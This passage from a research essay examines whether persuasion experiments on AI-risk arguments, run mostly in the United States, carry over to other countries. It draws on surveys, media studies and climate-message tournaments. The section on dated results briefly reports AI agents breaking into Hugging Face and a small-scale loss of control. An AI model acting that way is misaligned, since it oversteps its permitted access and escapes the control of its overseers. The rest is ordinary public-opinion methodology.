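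But much of this may reflect national opinion rather than anything particular to the left. In the same survey, 50% of all Americans and 46% of all Britons said AI was already having negative effects on society, so progressives were at most 11 points above their national average. Only 35% of the public on the continent agreed, so the Polish left may simply resemble other Poles. To show that parties matter, we would need to compare left and right within each country, but Dessewffy gives no figures for the right, or for the left in France, Germany or Italy.

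Other surveys find little difference between left and right. Lundgren and Tallberg found that ideology predicted neither support for regulating AI nor the preference for safety over innovation. However, they pooled their seven countries for this analysis, so opposite left-right differences in individual countries could have cancelled out. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed a European survey in which 95% of left-leaning and 87% of right-leaning respondents supported regulation.

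Voters can also follow their parties on AI only if the parties talk about it, which parties rarely do. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 for words related to AI and automation, then had a language model classify the 19,411 matching speeches. Even in 2026, only about 0.6% of all speeches concerned AI and work. Among the speeches that took a clear view of AI, about nine in ten from radical-left parties called it a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunities in 80–86% of theirs, and social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

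Spaniards and Americans do not simply repeat what their politicians say about AI. Spain's and Italy's parliaments were among the more inclined to describe AI as a threat, while the American, Canadian and German ones leaned strongly towards opportunity. In YouGov's surveys, however, Spaniards were the most positive public and Americans were among the most negative.

What politicians say in parliament does not predict the effect of the jobs speech any better. Italians responded more strongly than Germans, as one might expect if Italian politicians had already made the threat familiar. But Americans, whose politicians stress opportunity, responded about as strongly as Italians when the pessimistic speech was compared with the optimistic one.

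What looks like a difference between left and right may also be one between government and opposition. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely to call AI an opportunity and opposition parties more likely to call it a threat. This could explain why Republicans trusted their country to regulate AI more than Democrats did in 2025, with a Republican in the White House. In Britain, where Labour governs, Diffusion found that voters who had stayed with Labour were less anxious about AI than those who had left. (People who have given up on a government may of course worry more about everything.)

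All this makes it risky to apply results for American partisans to other countries. In Engagious' July focus groups, liberals found warnings from AI executives fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If the liberals were convinced because they already disliked AI, Spanish socialists, who apparently don't dislike it much, might react more like American conservatives. If the liberals were convinced because they trust experts, Spanish socialists might react like them. The focus groups don't show which explanation is right, so a campaigner in Madrid has no good reason to assume that a Spanish party's supporters will react like those of a similar American party.

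### News coverage

People learn from news coverage which dangers exist and how seriously to take them. This coverage could make an argument about AI risk more or less persuasive. Someone who has read a dozen articles about deepfakes may believe a warning about them more readily, or may learn nothing new from it. Either a large or a small effect in a country with alarming newspapers would therefore fit the theory that media coverage explains national differences, so a useful test would have to measure what people had already read.

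American news coverage of AI is gloomy. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify the moral of each article. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, such as a lesson about risk or greed.

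However, North American news was negative about other subjects too. About 33% of its AI articles were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions, but so were 41% of its articles on other topics. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. The adjustment may go too far, because a warning about AI itself makes an article more negative. Still, news that is negative about other subjects too gives Americans no special reason to single out AI.

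News coverage of AI's harms also differs among English-speaking countries. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), 31.1% of American articles on AI's harms covered malicious use, compared with 38.0% of British and 38.6% of Australian articles. American articles were slightly more likely than British ones to cover failures and dangerous capabilities of AI systems themselves. On this evidence, a misuse argument should be more familiar to Britons than to Americans.

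American outlets differed even more by political leaning. Right-wing outlets covered malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, 12 points above the American average. They wrote about governments using AI to push a left-wing agenda, while left-wing outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right content. American readers would therefore think of different culprits when told that "the wrong people could misuse AI". Right-wing outlets also wrote about AI escaping control or wiping out humanity, yet in Engagious' first groups it was the conservatives who found such warnings unconvincing.

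Both comparisons leave out continental Europe and cover only English-language outlets, which reach a narrow public in India. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) analysed 1,682 headlines published from June 2022 to May 2023 in ten newspapers from Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Its "anxiety index" was based on features such as describing AI as if it acted on its own, references to an uncertain future, and clickbait. The *Manchester Evening News*, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* scored highest. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Le Monde* and the Spanish regional paper *La Voz de Galicia* scored lowest.

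This fits YouGov's finding that English-speaking publics are more negative about AI. But the index counts easily readable headlines as more anxious, so English headlines may score higher only because their words are short. American newspapers also haven't always been gloomier than European ones. *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 35 articles, found that American coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic and European coverage was more balanced.

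The clearest contrast is China, where a study cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that state-aligned media expressed plenty of national pride and optimism and almost never mentioned risks. In Rosendorf and colleagues' experiment on autonomous weapons, information about risk had similar effects in China, Brazil, Germany and the United States. If unfamiliar warnings worked best, the effect should have been unusually strong in China.

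### From coverage to opinion

News can change opinions, at least briefly. Reading Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about AI catastrophe made Americans rate AI as more capable of causing existential risks. This doesn't show that newspapers explain why countries differ. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2023 study that links differences in coverage across Europe to differences in opinion, but opinion could be driving the coverage, since newspapers also write what their readers want to read.

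Media coverage of AI has recently become more negative, while public trust in AI has risen. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the media-analysis firm CARMA, compares 6,006 articles from 45 countries and territories with a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries. In the first half of 2026, the share of positive articles was 10 percentage points lower than in 2025, and the share of negative articles was 15 points higher. Public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% over the same period.

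Sanchis suggests that people's own experience of AI now matters more than headlines, but also that messages about AI as a "trusted partner" may be persuading people. These explanations give the media opposite roles, and the worldwide averages don't show which is right. Coverage and trust could have moved together in some countries without this showing in the averages. With 300 or 400 respondents in each country, the survey could detect only large national changes.

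None of these studies tests whether public-service broadcasting makes people calmer about AI, or whether following English-language debate makes them more worried. Both ideas are plausible, since a strong public broadcaster might give less space to sensational claims, and a Dane who reads American news might pick up American fears.

Canada fits the second idea poorly. Most Canadians can follow American news without translation, yet in YouGov's surveys from late 2025 they were almost evenly split on AI's effect on society, while the French were clearly more negative. Researchers could test the idea properly by paying a random group of Danes to read an American newspaper for a month, then showing them and a comparison group the same warning.

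### Trust in government

Many arguments about AI conclude that the government should act. People who think their government is incompetent or corrupt may accept that AI is dangerous but still oppose government action. In countries where many people distrust the government, a warning might therefore increase worry without increasing support for new laws.

People can distrust their government's ability to control AI and still want stronger laws on it. In Diffusion's survey of Britons, 85% wanted stronger laws and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65% must have held both views. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that trust in government didn't predict whether people thought AI needed regulation.

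Their analysis compared people within the same country, however, so it can't show whether a distrustful country responds differently from a trusting one. It also concerns only baseline support for regulation. Trust could have no effect on that support and still be a *moderator*, a trait that makes an argument work better or worse. To test this, researchers would have to measure trust before people read the argument, then compare the argument's effect on those who trust the government and those who don't. If the two groups are about equal in size, this takes as many people as measuring an equally large difference between two countries.

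Distrust may matter more for which remedies people prefer. Britain's Alarmed Populists rated the message about an independent regulator highly, though only 3% of them trust the government on AI. They may have liked the regulator's independence, but the message also promised powers to switch off unsafe systems.

### Democracy and individualism

People in less democratic countries tend to accept AI more readily, according to *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a working paper from a Hungarian research institute. The paper combined a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10.

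One theory is that people used to governments making decisions behind closed doors demand fewer explanations from a machine. If so, complaints that AI is opaque and unaccountable should persuade fewer people in China than in Germany. The theory applies less to warnings that AI will take jobs.

Kiss and Rosa-García found that each extra point on the Democracy Index was associated with 0.133 points less acceptance of AI. This fell to 0.046 points after they controlled for age, sex, education, national income and knowledge of AI. At that rate, two countries two points apart on the index would differ in acceptance by less than a tenth of a point. How democratic a country is therefore probably explains little of the difference in acceptance between Western democracies.

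Excluding China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which could have been driving the result, made it slightly stronger. The result also held with the Democracy Index from 2017, so recent effects of AI on democracy probably don't explain it. But for a separate measure of trust in AI, the relationship was no longer statistically significant with all the controls.

Kiss and Rosa-García also tested individualism, meaning how much a society values personal autonomy over loyalty to a group, in the 42 countries with available data. More individualist countries initially appeared to accept AI less, but this relationship disappeared with the full set of controls, while the relationship between democracy and AI acceptance remained.

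The models with those controls have many variables for the number of countries. The full model has 11 explanatory variables for 47 countries, and adding individualism makes 12 for 42. Knowledge of AI is also a questionable control, because people who accept AI may learn about it by using it. The survey used online panels, which usually overrepresent educated people in poorer countries. Kiss and Rosa-García describe their results as correlations, and the survey did not test persuasion, since respondents were not given any arguments to read.

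### Brains, machines and journeys

How people picture AI could affect which warnings make sense to them. People who think of it as a machine may wonder why we can't turn it off, as a participant in one of Diffusion's focus groups did, while people who think of it as a mind may find it easier to imagine AI resisting. If so, loss-of-control arguments should work better in countries where more people think of AI as a mind.

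Diffusion asked 2,911 Britons to explain AI to a friend who knew little about it, and sorted the metaphors they used into 50 types. It then compared these metaphors with 465 from parliamentary debates, industry testimony, advocacy and other elite sources.

| Metaphor | Public, % | Elites, % |
|---|---|---|
| Brain or body | 23.8 | 5 |
| Machine | 21.9 | 8 |
| Journey | 2.3 | 19 |
| Race | almost none | 6 |
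| Power and status | about 8 | 0 |

Diffusion concludes that politicians speak a language the public doesn't use, but the two groups were doing different things. A minister defending a policy will naturally talk about where the country is going, while someone explaining AI to a friend has to say what it is. If Diffusion had asked ministers to do the same, they might have talked about brains too.

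Still, ordinary Britons almost never mentioned races when describing AI. This fits the split-sample test, in which the phrase "before China does" hardly raised the share who thought British AI was important. Alarmed Populists also used mythical or science-fiction metaphors more than any other segment (18%, compared with 10.8% overall), and they liked the message about runaway AI once they had thought about it. But their fear may have led them to use those metaphors, rather than the other way round. Researchers could test whether metaphors matter by describing AI as a brain to some people and as a machine to others, then giving everyone the same warning.

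Diffusion calls its survey the first to apply this coding method to nationally representative opinion data. Stone had earlier applied it to political speeches and hearings in the United States, Britain and the EU, which allows a comparison of elites but not of publics. Bode and colleagues surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States, but asked about stories rather than metaphors. Researchers therefore cannot yet directly check, on Diffusion's measure, whether Germans or Brazilians picture AI differently from Britons.

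### Too few countries for so many causes

Suppose an argument raises support for regulation by 4 points more in the United States and Britain than in Germany and Spain. The first two countries share a language and much of their media, have two parties that have long dominated national politics, and make it fairly easy to dismiss workers. We could try to separate these causes with an equation for the effect in each country:

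effect = a + b₁ × English-language media + b₂ × two dominant parties + b₃ × weak job protection

In this simplified picture, each trait is 1 in the United States and Britain and 0 in Germany and Spain, so the data show only that b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 4. The media could account for all 4 points, or the parties could, or the media could add 6 points while weak job protection subtracts 2. Surveying a million people in each country would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how much each trait contributes.

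Dessewffy suggests three other possible explanations. Americans are more opposed to having data centres nearby. In Mandate's survey, 63% of them said that one next door would be bad news, compared with roughly 21–32% in the European countries. Dessewffy also thinks that layoffs attributed to AI have not yet begun in Europe. The third explanation is chatbot use, since only 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans use a chatbot every week, compared with 65% of Spaniards. This fits Spain but not France or Poland, where YouGov found that fewer people used AI weekly in their personal lives than in the United States.

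With so few countries, some national trait will nearly always seem to explain the differences between them. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech had its largest effect in Italy and its smallest in Germany, with the United States in between. Three countries can be ranked in six ways, so an irrelevant trait has a one in six chance of producing the same order. Someone who tries ten irrelevant, unrelated traits has an 84% chance of finding at least one that matches.

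Countries that break the usual pattern, such as Ireland and Switzerland, would be more useful additions than Australia and New Zealand, which share so much with Britain and the United States. Ireland is English-speaking but uses proportional representation and belongs to the EU. French- and German-speaking Swiss have the same federal government but follow different media. If an argument persuaded both groups equally well, language and media would be less likely to explain a gap between France and Germany.

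The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 people in Britain and seven continental countries. The social divides over AI and job security were very similar in all eight countries, so it is less likely that a peculiarly British social conflict explains why Britons are gloomier.

A better approach is to vary a suspected cause at random. Researchers could attribute the same warning about jobs to a left-wing party, a right-wing party or no party, and repeat the experiment in several countries. This would show how much party labels change the warning's effect in each country, but not why they matter more in some countries than in others.

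## How far results from the United States carry over

A campaigner in Berlin who expects a warning about AI to work as well in Germany as it did in an American experiment is relying on four premises:

- The same kinds of people respond in the same way, and Germany has about as many of each kind as the American sample did.
- The translated warning means the same thing to Germans.
- The survey question means the same thing too, and it measures something the campaigner cares about.
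- Nothing about Germany as a setting, such as its laws, parties or recent news, changes how people respond.

Political scientists use the term "external validity" for whether a result holds outside its own study. They divide it into four parts that match these premises: populations, treatments (here, the messages), outcomes and contexts. Studies rarely analyse it formally. Between 2015 and 2019, only 11% of the experimental studies in the *American Political Science Review*, a leading journal, did so in their main text.

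All four premises can fail for arguments about AI. The one about people can fail because populations differ in age. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech about jobs made people over 65 more willing to sign a petition, but barely changed average willingness. In Nigeria, where few people are that old, the same speech would probably have a smaller average effect.

Even a perfectly translated message can change its meaning, because a company in California, for example, is foreign to readers outside the United States. Leaving out the country's name doesn't fully solve this. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* describes experiments in Brazil, China, Japan, Sweden and Ukraine that encouraged people to think about an unnamed country in the abstract. About 20% thought of a specific one anyway. If a campaigner warns that "a hostile state could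 use AI against us", a Ukrainian will think of Russia, while a Brazilian may think of no particular country.

A survey might measure an argument's effect by asking whether the government should do more to regulate AI. An American who says yes may want a first broad federal law. Germany already has the EU's AI Act, so a German who says yes wants something beyond it, and one who says no may be content with the existing rules.

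The setting is the likeliest reason why Battiston and colleagues' speech raised demand for intervention so much more in Italy than in Germany. Italians and Germans read the same speech and answered the same question. (The translations may have differed in tone, which would be a failure of the message instead.)

An experiment can show how a factor changes an argument's effect only if that factor varies among the participants. Trust in government varies among Americans, so an American experiment can test it. But the United States doesn't get most of its AI from abroad, so an experiment confined to that country can't show how such dependence changes an argument's effect, however many people take part.

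### Adjusting for a different mix of people

When only the mix of people differs, researchers can correct for it by reweighting. They measure the argument's effect in each group, multiply it by that group's share of the population abroad, and add up the results:

expected effect abroad = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share abroad)

Suppose an argument raises support for regulation by 8 points among people who distrust their government and by 2 points among people who trust it. If 60% of Americans distrust their government, the effect in the United States is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 points. In a country where 30% do, the expected effect is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 points.

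Suppose an argument adds 8 points among distrustful people and 2 among everyone else. It would add 5.6 points in a country where 60% of people are distrustful and 3.8 in one where 30% are. The 1.8-point gap is the difference in shares (0.3) times the difference in effects (6 points). In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians but only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI. If everyone else is counted as distrustful, this hypothetical argument would add 2.7 points in India and 6.7 in Greece, so even these extremes would be only 4 points apart.

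A different mix of people is therefore a poor explanation for a gap as large as the 8.1 points between Italy and Germany. If a trait were 30 percentage points more common among Italians than among Germans, the speech would have to work 27 points better on people with that trait than on people without it to produce that gap.

Reweighting also assumes that a distrustful person abroad responds like a distrustful American, which may be wrong. Perhaps distrustful Americans think their government is too close to the AI companies, and so welcome a demand for tougher rules. Distrustful people in the second country may fear the police and not want the state to have more power over software. If the argument has no effect on them, its overall effect in that country is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, well below the predicted 3.8. If it lowers their support by 6 points, the overall effect is −0.4 points,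 a slight drop in support. More American data would make the prediction more precise but would not correct this error.

The method also needs data on every trait that affects both who took part and how they responded. Statisticians can combine a model of who takes part with a model of how people respond, so that the estimate is still right if one of the models is wrong, but this doesn't correct for a trait that nobody measured.

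Results from the United States would carry over to other countries if nearly everyone responded to an argument in the same way. There is some evidence for this. When researchers repeated 27 survey experiments on cheap online samples, the results closely matched those from nationally representative samples, even though the two groups of people were quite different.

### Foreign policy experiments in seven democracies

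The most encouraging evidence that American results apply elsewhere comes from research on international relations. In January and February 2023, political scientists repeated four well-known American experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. They used the same texts and questions everywhere and recruited respondents through one company.

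The experiments tested whether people punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, whether they are less willing to attack a democracy, whether international law changes their views, and whether they object more to investment from countries that restrict foreign investment themselves. Of the 28 combinations of country and experiment, 25 showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and none showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The samples differed clearly in age, education and ideology, so the results weren't similar just because the same sort of person takes surveys everywhere.

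The clearest exception was India, where people were as willing to attack a democracy as a non-democracy. Indian respondents supported democratic norms the least, which may partly explain this. The researchers also suspect that India's long conflict with Pakistan, which has been a democracy for much of its history, influenced the answers. If so, no one could have predicted the result from an American sample.

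The direction of the effects carried over better than their size. Averaged over the seven countries, two of the effects were about half as large as in the original American studies, one was about two thirds as large, and one was similar. Unusually large results are more likely to become well known, and they tend to shrink when a study is repeated in any country, so the smaller effects don't show that Americans are easier to persuade. The surveys were also too small to compare effect sizes between countries.

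The team had chosen experiments that were simple, that had worked reliably in the United States, and that tested theories meant to apply everywhere. They also ran a fifth test, on whether people punish a leader for making a threat at all. They expected people to disagree on this, since hawks like belligerent leaders and doves don't. The effect was positive in three countries, negative in two and absent in two.

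This suggests that campaigners can use American data alone to judge roughly which arguments will carry over. An argument that moves nearly all Americans in the same direction has a decent chance of doing the same elsewhere, while one that raises support among some Americans and lowers it among others could do either abroad. By this standard, the argument about racing China is risky to use in other countries. In Diffusion's Californian survey, naming China made Alarmed Populists much keener on advancing American AI and Market Optimists much less keen. The jobs argument looks safer, since the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention in all three countries where it was tested, though the increase in Germany was not statistically significant.

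But responses to arguments about AI could vary more between countries than responses in these experiments, because readers bring more of their own experience to the subject. People reading about an invented military crisis have little to go on except the text, whereas people reading about AI may have used it recently, and may live under a government that has just praised it or banned it from schools.

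### Climate messages in 63 countries

Climate change is closer to AI in this respect, because people have heard about it from politicians, newspapers and each other. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of persuading people to act on it, with 59,440 participants from 63 countries, between July 2022 and July 2023. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of the messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage.

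The effects were small. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief in it the most, by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. "Doom and gloom" messages raised the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by about 12 points.

None of the 11 messages increased the amount of work people did on a tedious task that funded tree planting, and the gloomy ones reduced it. Part of the reason may be that people who had spent longer on a message had less patience left for the task. A campaign that had asked only about social media would have judged the gloomy messages the most effective, and a campaign testing warnings about extinction could easily make the same mistake.

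Political differences can also depend on which outcome a study measures. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 51,224 people from 60 countries in the same project. Liberals believed in climate change and supported climate policy more than conservatives did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many trees they planted.

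According to Vlasceanu and colleagues, the best messages had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than in the world as a whole. A message that worked in the United States will therefore probably have a smaller effect abroad, at least outside the West.

The evidence on individual countries is much weaker. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention that telling people about the scientific consensus raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. Both changes could be due to chance. Only 411 Romanians took part, or about 34 for each message. If people's answers typically differ from the average by 20 points, comparing two groups of that size gives a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the 9% rise is only about 6 or 7 points. With 11 messages and 63 countries, there are 693 such effects on policy support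 alone, so many contrasts like this will appear by chance.

Differences between people are clearer than differences between countries. Most messages strengthened belief mainly among the uncertain, because people who were already convinced could not become much more so. The gloomy messages lowered support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change. If frightening messages about AI work the same way, an extinction argument could raise support for regulation in a country where most people are worried about AI and lower it where most are not. Reweighting American data could predict this difference, because many Americans are not worried either.

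Arguments about AI may well have larger effects than arguments about climate change, and those effects may well differ more between countries. Average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100 and varied little between countries, whereas worry about AI varies a great deal. Most people have also had decades to form a view on climate change. Arguments about AI are more likely to be new to people, though which people will depend on the country.

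### Where the research takes place

In Dreksler and colleagues' database of survey questions about AI, which covers 2014 to 2023, about 31% of the questions went only to people in the United States and 10% only to people in the United Kingdom. Roughly three quarters went only to people in the Global North, and fewer than one in ten only to people in the Global South. The database contains only questions in English, so it probably exaggerates the imbalance.

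The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found a similar pattern among 251 studies published from 2011 to 2025. The United States appeared in 28.3% of them, Germany in 9.6%, the United Kingdom in 9.2% and China in 8.4%. Most were ordinary surveys, and only 12.4% were survey experiments. Only 10.4% of the studies compared several countries. If these were as likely as the rest to be experiments, about three of the 251 studies would be experiments that compared countries.

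The American share is not extreme by the standards of political science. Over two decades, nearly 60% of the international relations experiments in six leading journals used American participants, eight times as many as used participants from Israel, the next most common country. But that figure covers only experiments, while the figures for AI cover every kind of study, so the American share of message experiments on AI may well be just as high.

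A survey that covers many countries doesn't necessarily have a globally representative sample either. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) discusses the Moral Machine, an online experiment on the ethics of machines that collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most of the decisions came from North America, Europe and parts of South America, and very few came from Africa. The paper also reviewed 44 studies of public opinion on AI, and only 14 of them claimed to have a nationally representative sample of any country.

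A modest experiment in Poland would probably teach a campaigner in Warsaw more than a huge one in the United States. Another American experiment could still help by showing more precisely which groups respond to an argument, but it would add nothing about how the argument works in Poland, which is where the evidence is thinnest.

### Results with a date on them

A result about a subject that changes as fast as AI can also fail to hold in a later year, even within the same country. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls a finding's ability to hold at a later date "temporal validity" and argues that findings about fast-changing subjects may lose it quickly.

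Most message tests on AI risk are already old. They date from 2025 or earlier, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, before the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and before the public warnings of September 2026.

These events could have strengthened or weakened the effects. A warning about losing control may be more believable now that it has happened on a small scale. Or the people who were easiest to persuade may have already changed their minds after watching the news, leaving campaigners with people who are harder to persuade.

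Measuring such changes requires asking the same question repeatedly. When Dreksler and colleagues published their review in January 2025, they knew of no survey that had tracked American attitudes to AI this way. Germany had one, with about a thousand respondents a month between 2020 and 2024, but it ended before the events most relevant here.

The foreign policy experiments give some reason for optimism. The original American studies appeared between 2007 and 2020, and all four results held up, at least in direction, in the 2023 American sample. But they tested theories about war and trade, which people have argued about for centuries. AI is a newer subject, and a campaigner in Berlin who relies on an American result from 2024 has to assume that Germans respond as Americans did and that two years of news haven't changed the response.

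Repeating only the German half of such a comparison would not help much. If a German test in 2027 came out differently from an American test in 2024, the cause could be the country or the date. Researchers would have to repeat the American test at the same time, which is cheap and would also show how quickly these results go out of date.

### An experiment that would settle it

The obvious remedy is to test all the arguments in several countries in a single study. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* argues for such tournaments. Separate studies may disagree because they differ in sample, recruitment, task, outcome measure, statistical analysis, place or time of year, and a single study rules out most of these explanations.

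To test AI risk arguments, researchers would randomly assign people in each country to read an argument about jobs, misuse, loss of control or sovereignty, or an unrelated text of the same length. Each argument would need several versions, and every group would get the same attention checks. Bilingual reviewers would compare the translations. After the survey, participants would say whom or what they had pictured while reading.

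Researchers would also have to measure the same outcomes in every country. A good set would include support for a policy with a stated cost, how important people think AI is compared with other public problems, and whether they do something that takes effort, such as writing to a politician. A follow-up survey two months later would show whether any effects lasted.

Researchers would test the argument that relying on another country's AI threatens national sovereignty, but only outside the United States. Two groups would read the same sentences, except that the country named would be America for one group and China for the other.

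It is better to choose countries that differ from one another than countries that are convenient to study. Lundgren and Tallberg chose their seven countries to vary in region, political system, wealth and strength in AI, and recruited at least 2,000 people in each. If the countries in an experiment cover the full range of traits that matter, the effect in another country probably lies between the smallest and largest effects measured. Nobody can prove this from the data, but it is far more plausible for a set that includes Brazil, China and Germany than for one made up of Britain, Canada and the United States.

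Two thousand people per country would be too few for five groups. The climate project suggests that larger samples are feasible. If its 59,440 participants had come from seven countries instead of 63, each country would have had about 1,700 people in each of five groups. That is enough to reliably detect a country gap of about 7 points on a yes-or-no question, or about 5 points if researchers also ask for people's opinions beforehand and those opinions account for half the variation in the later answers. Testing fewer messages would also help. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on one kind of message, which allows larger groups for the same money.

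Such an experiment could also directly test whether American results carry over to other countries. Before looking at the German answers, researchers would predict each argument's effect in Germany from the American answers, reweighted to match Germans' age, education, trust in government and prior worry about AI. They would then compare these predictions with the effects measured in Germany. If such predictions were consistently close across countries, a campaigner in Nairobi could estimate fairly well which arguments work there from an American experiment and a cheap Kenyan poll. If the errors were as large as the effects themselves, the campaigner would need an experiment in Kenya.
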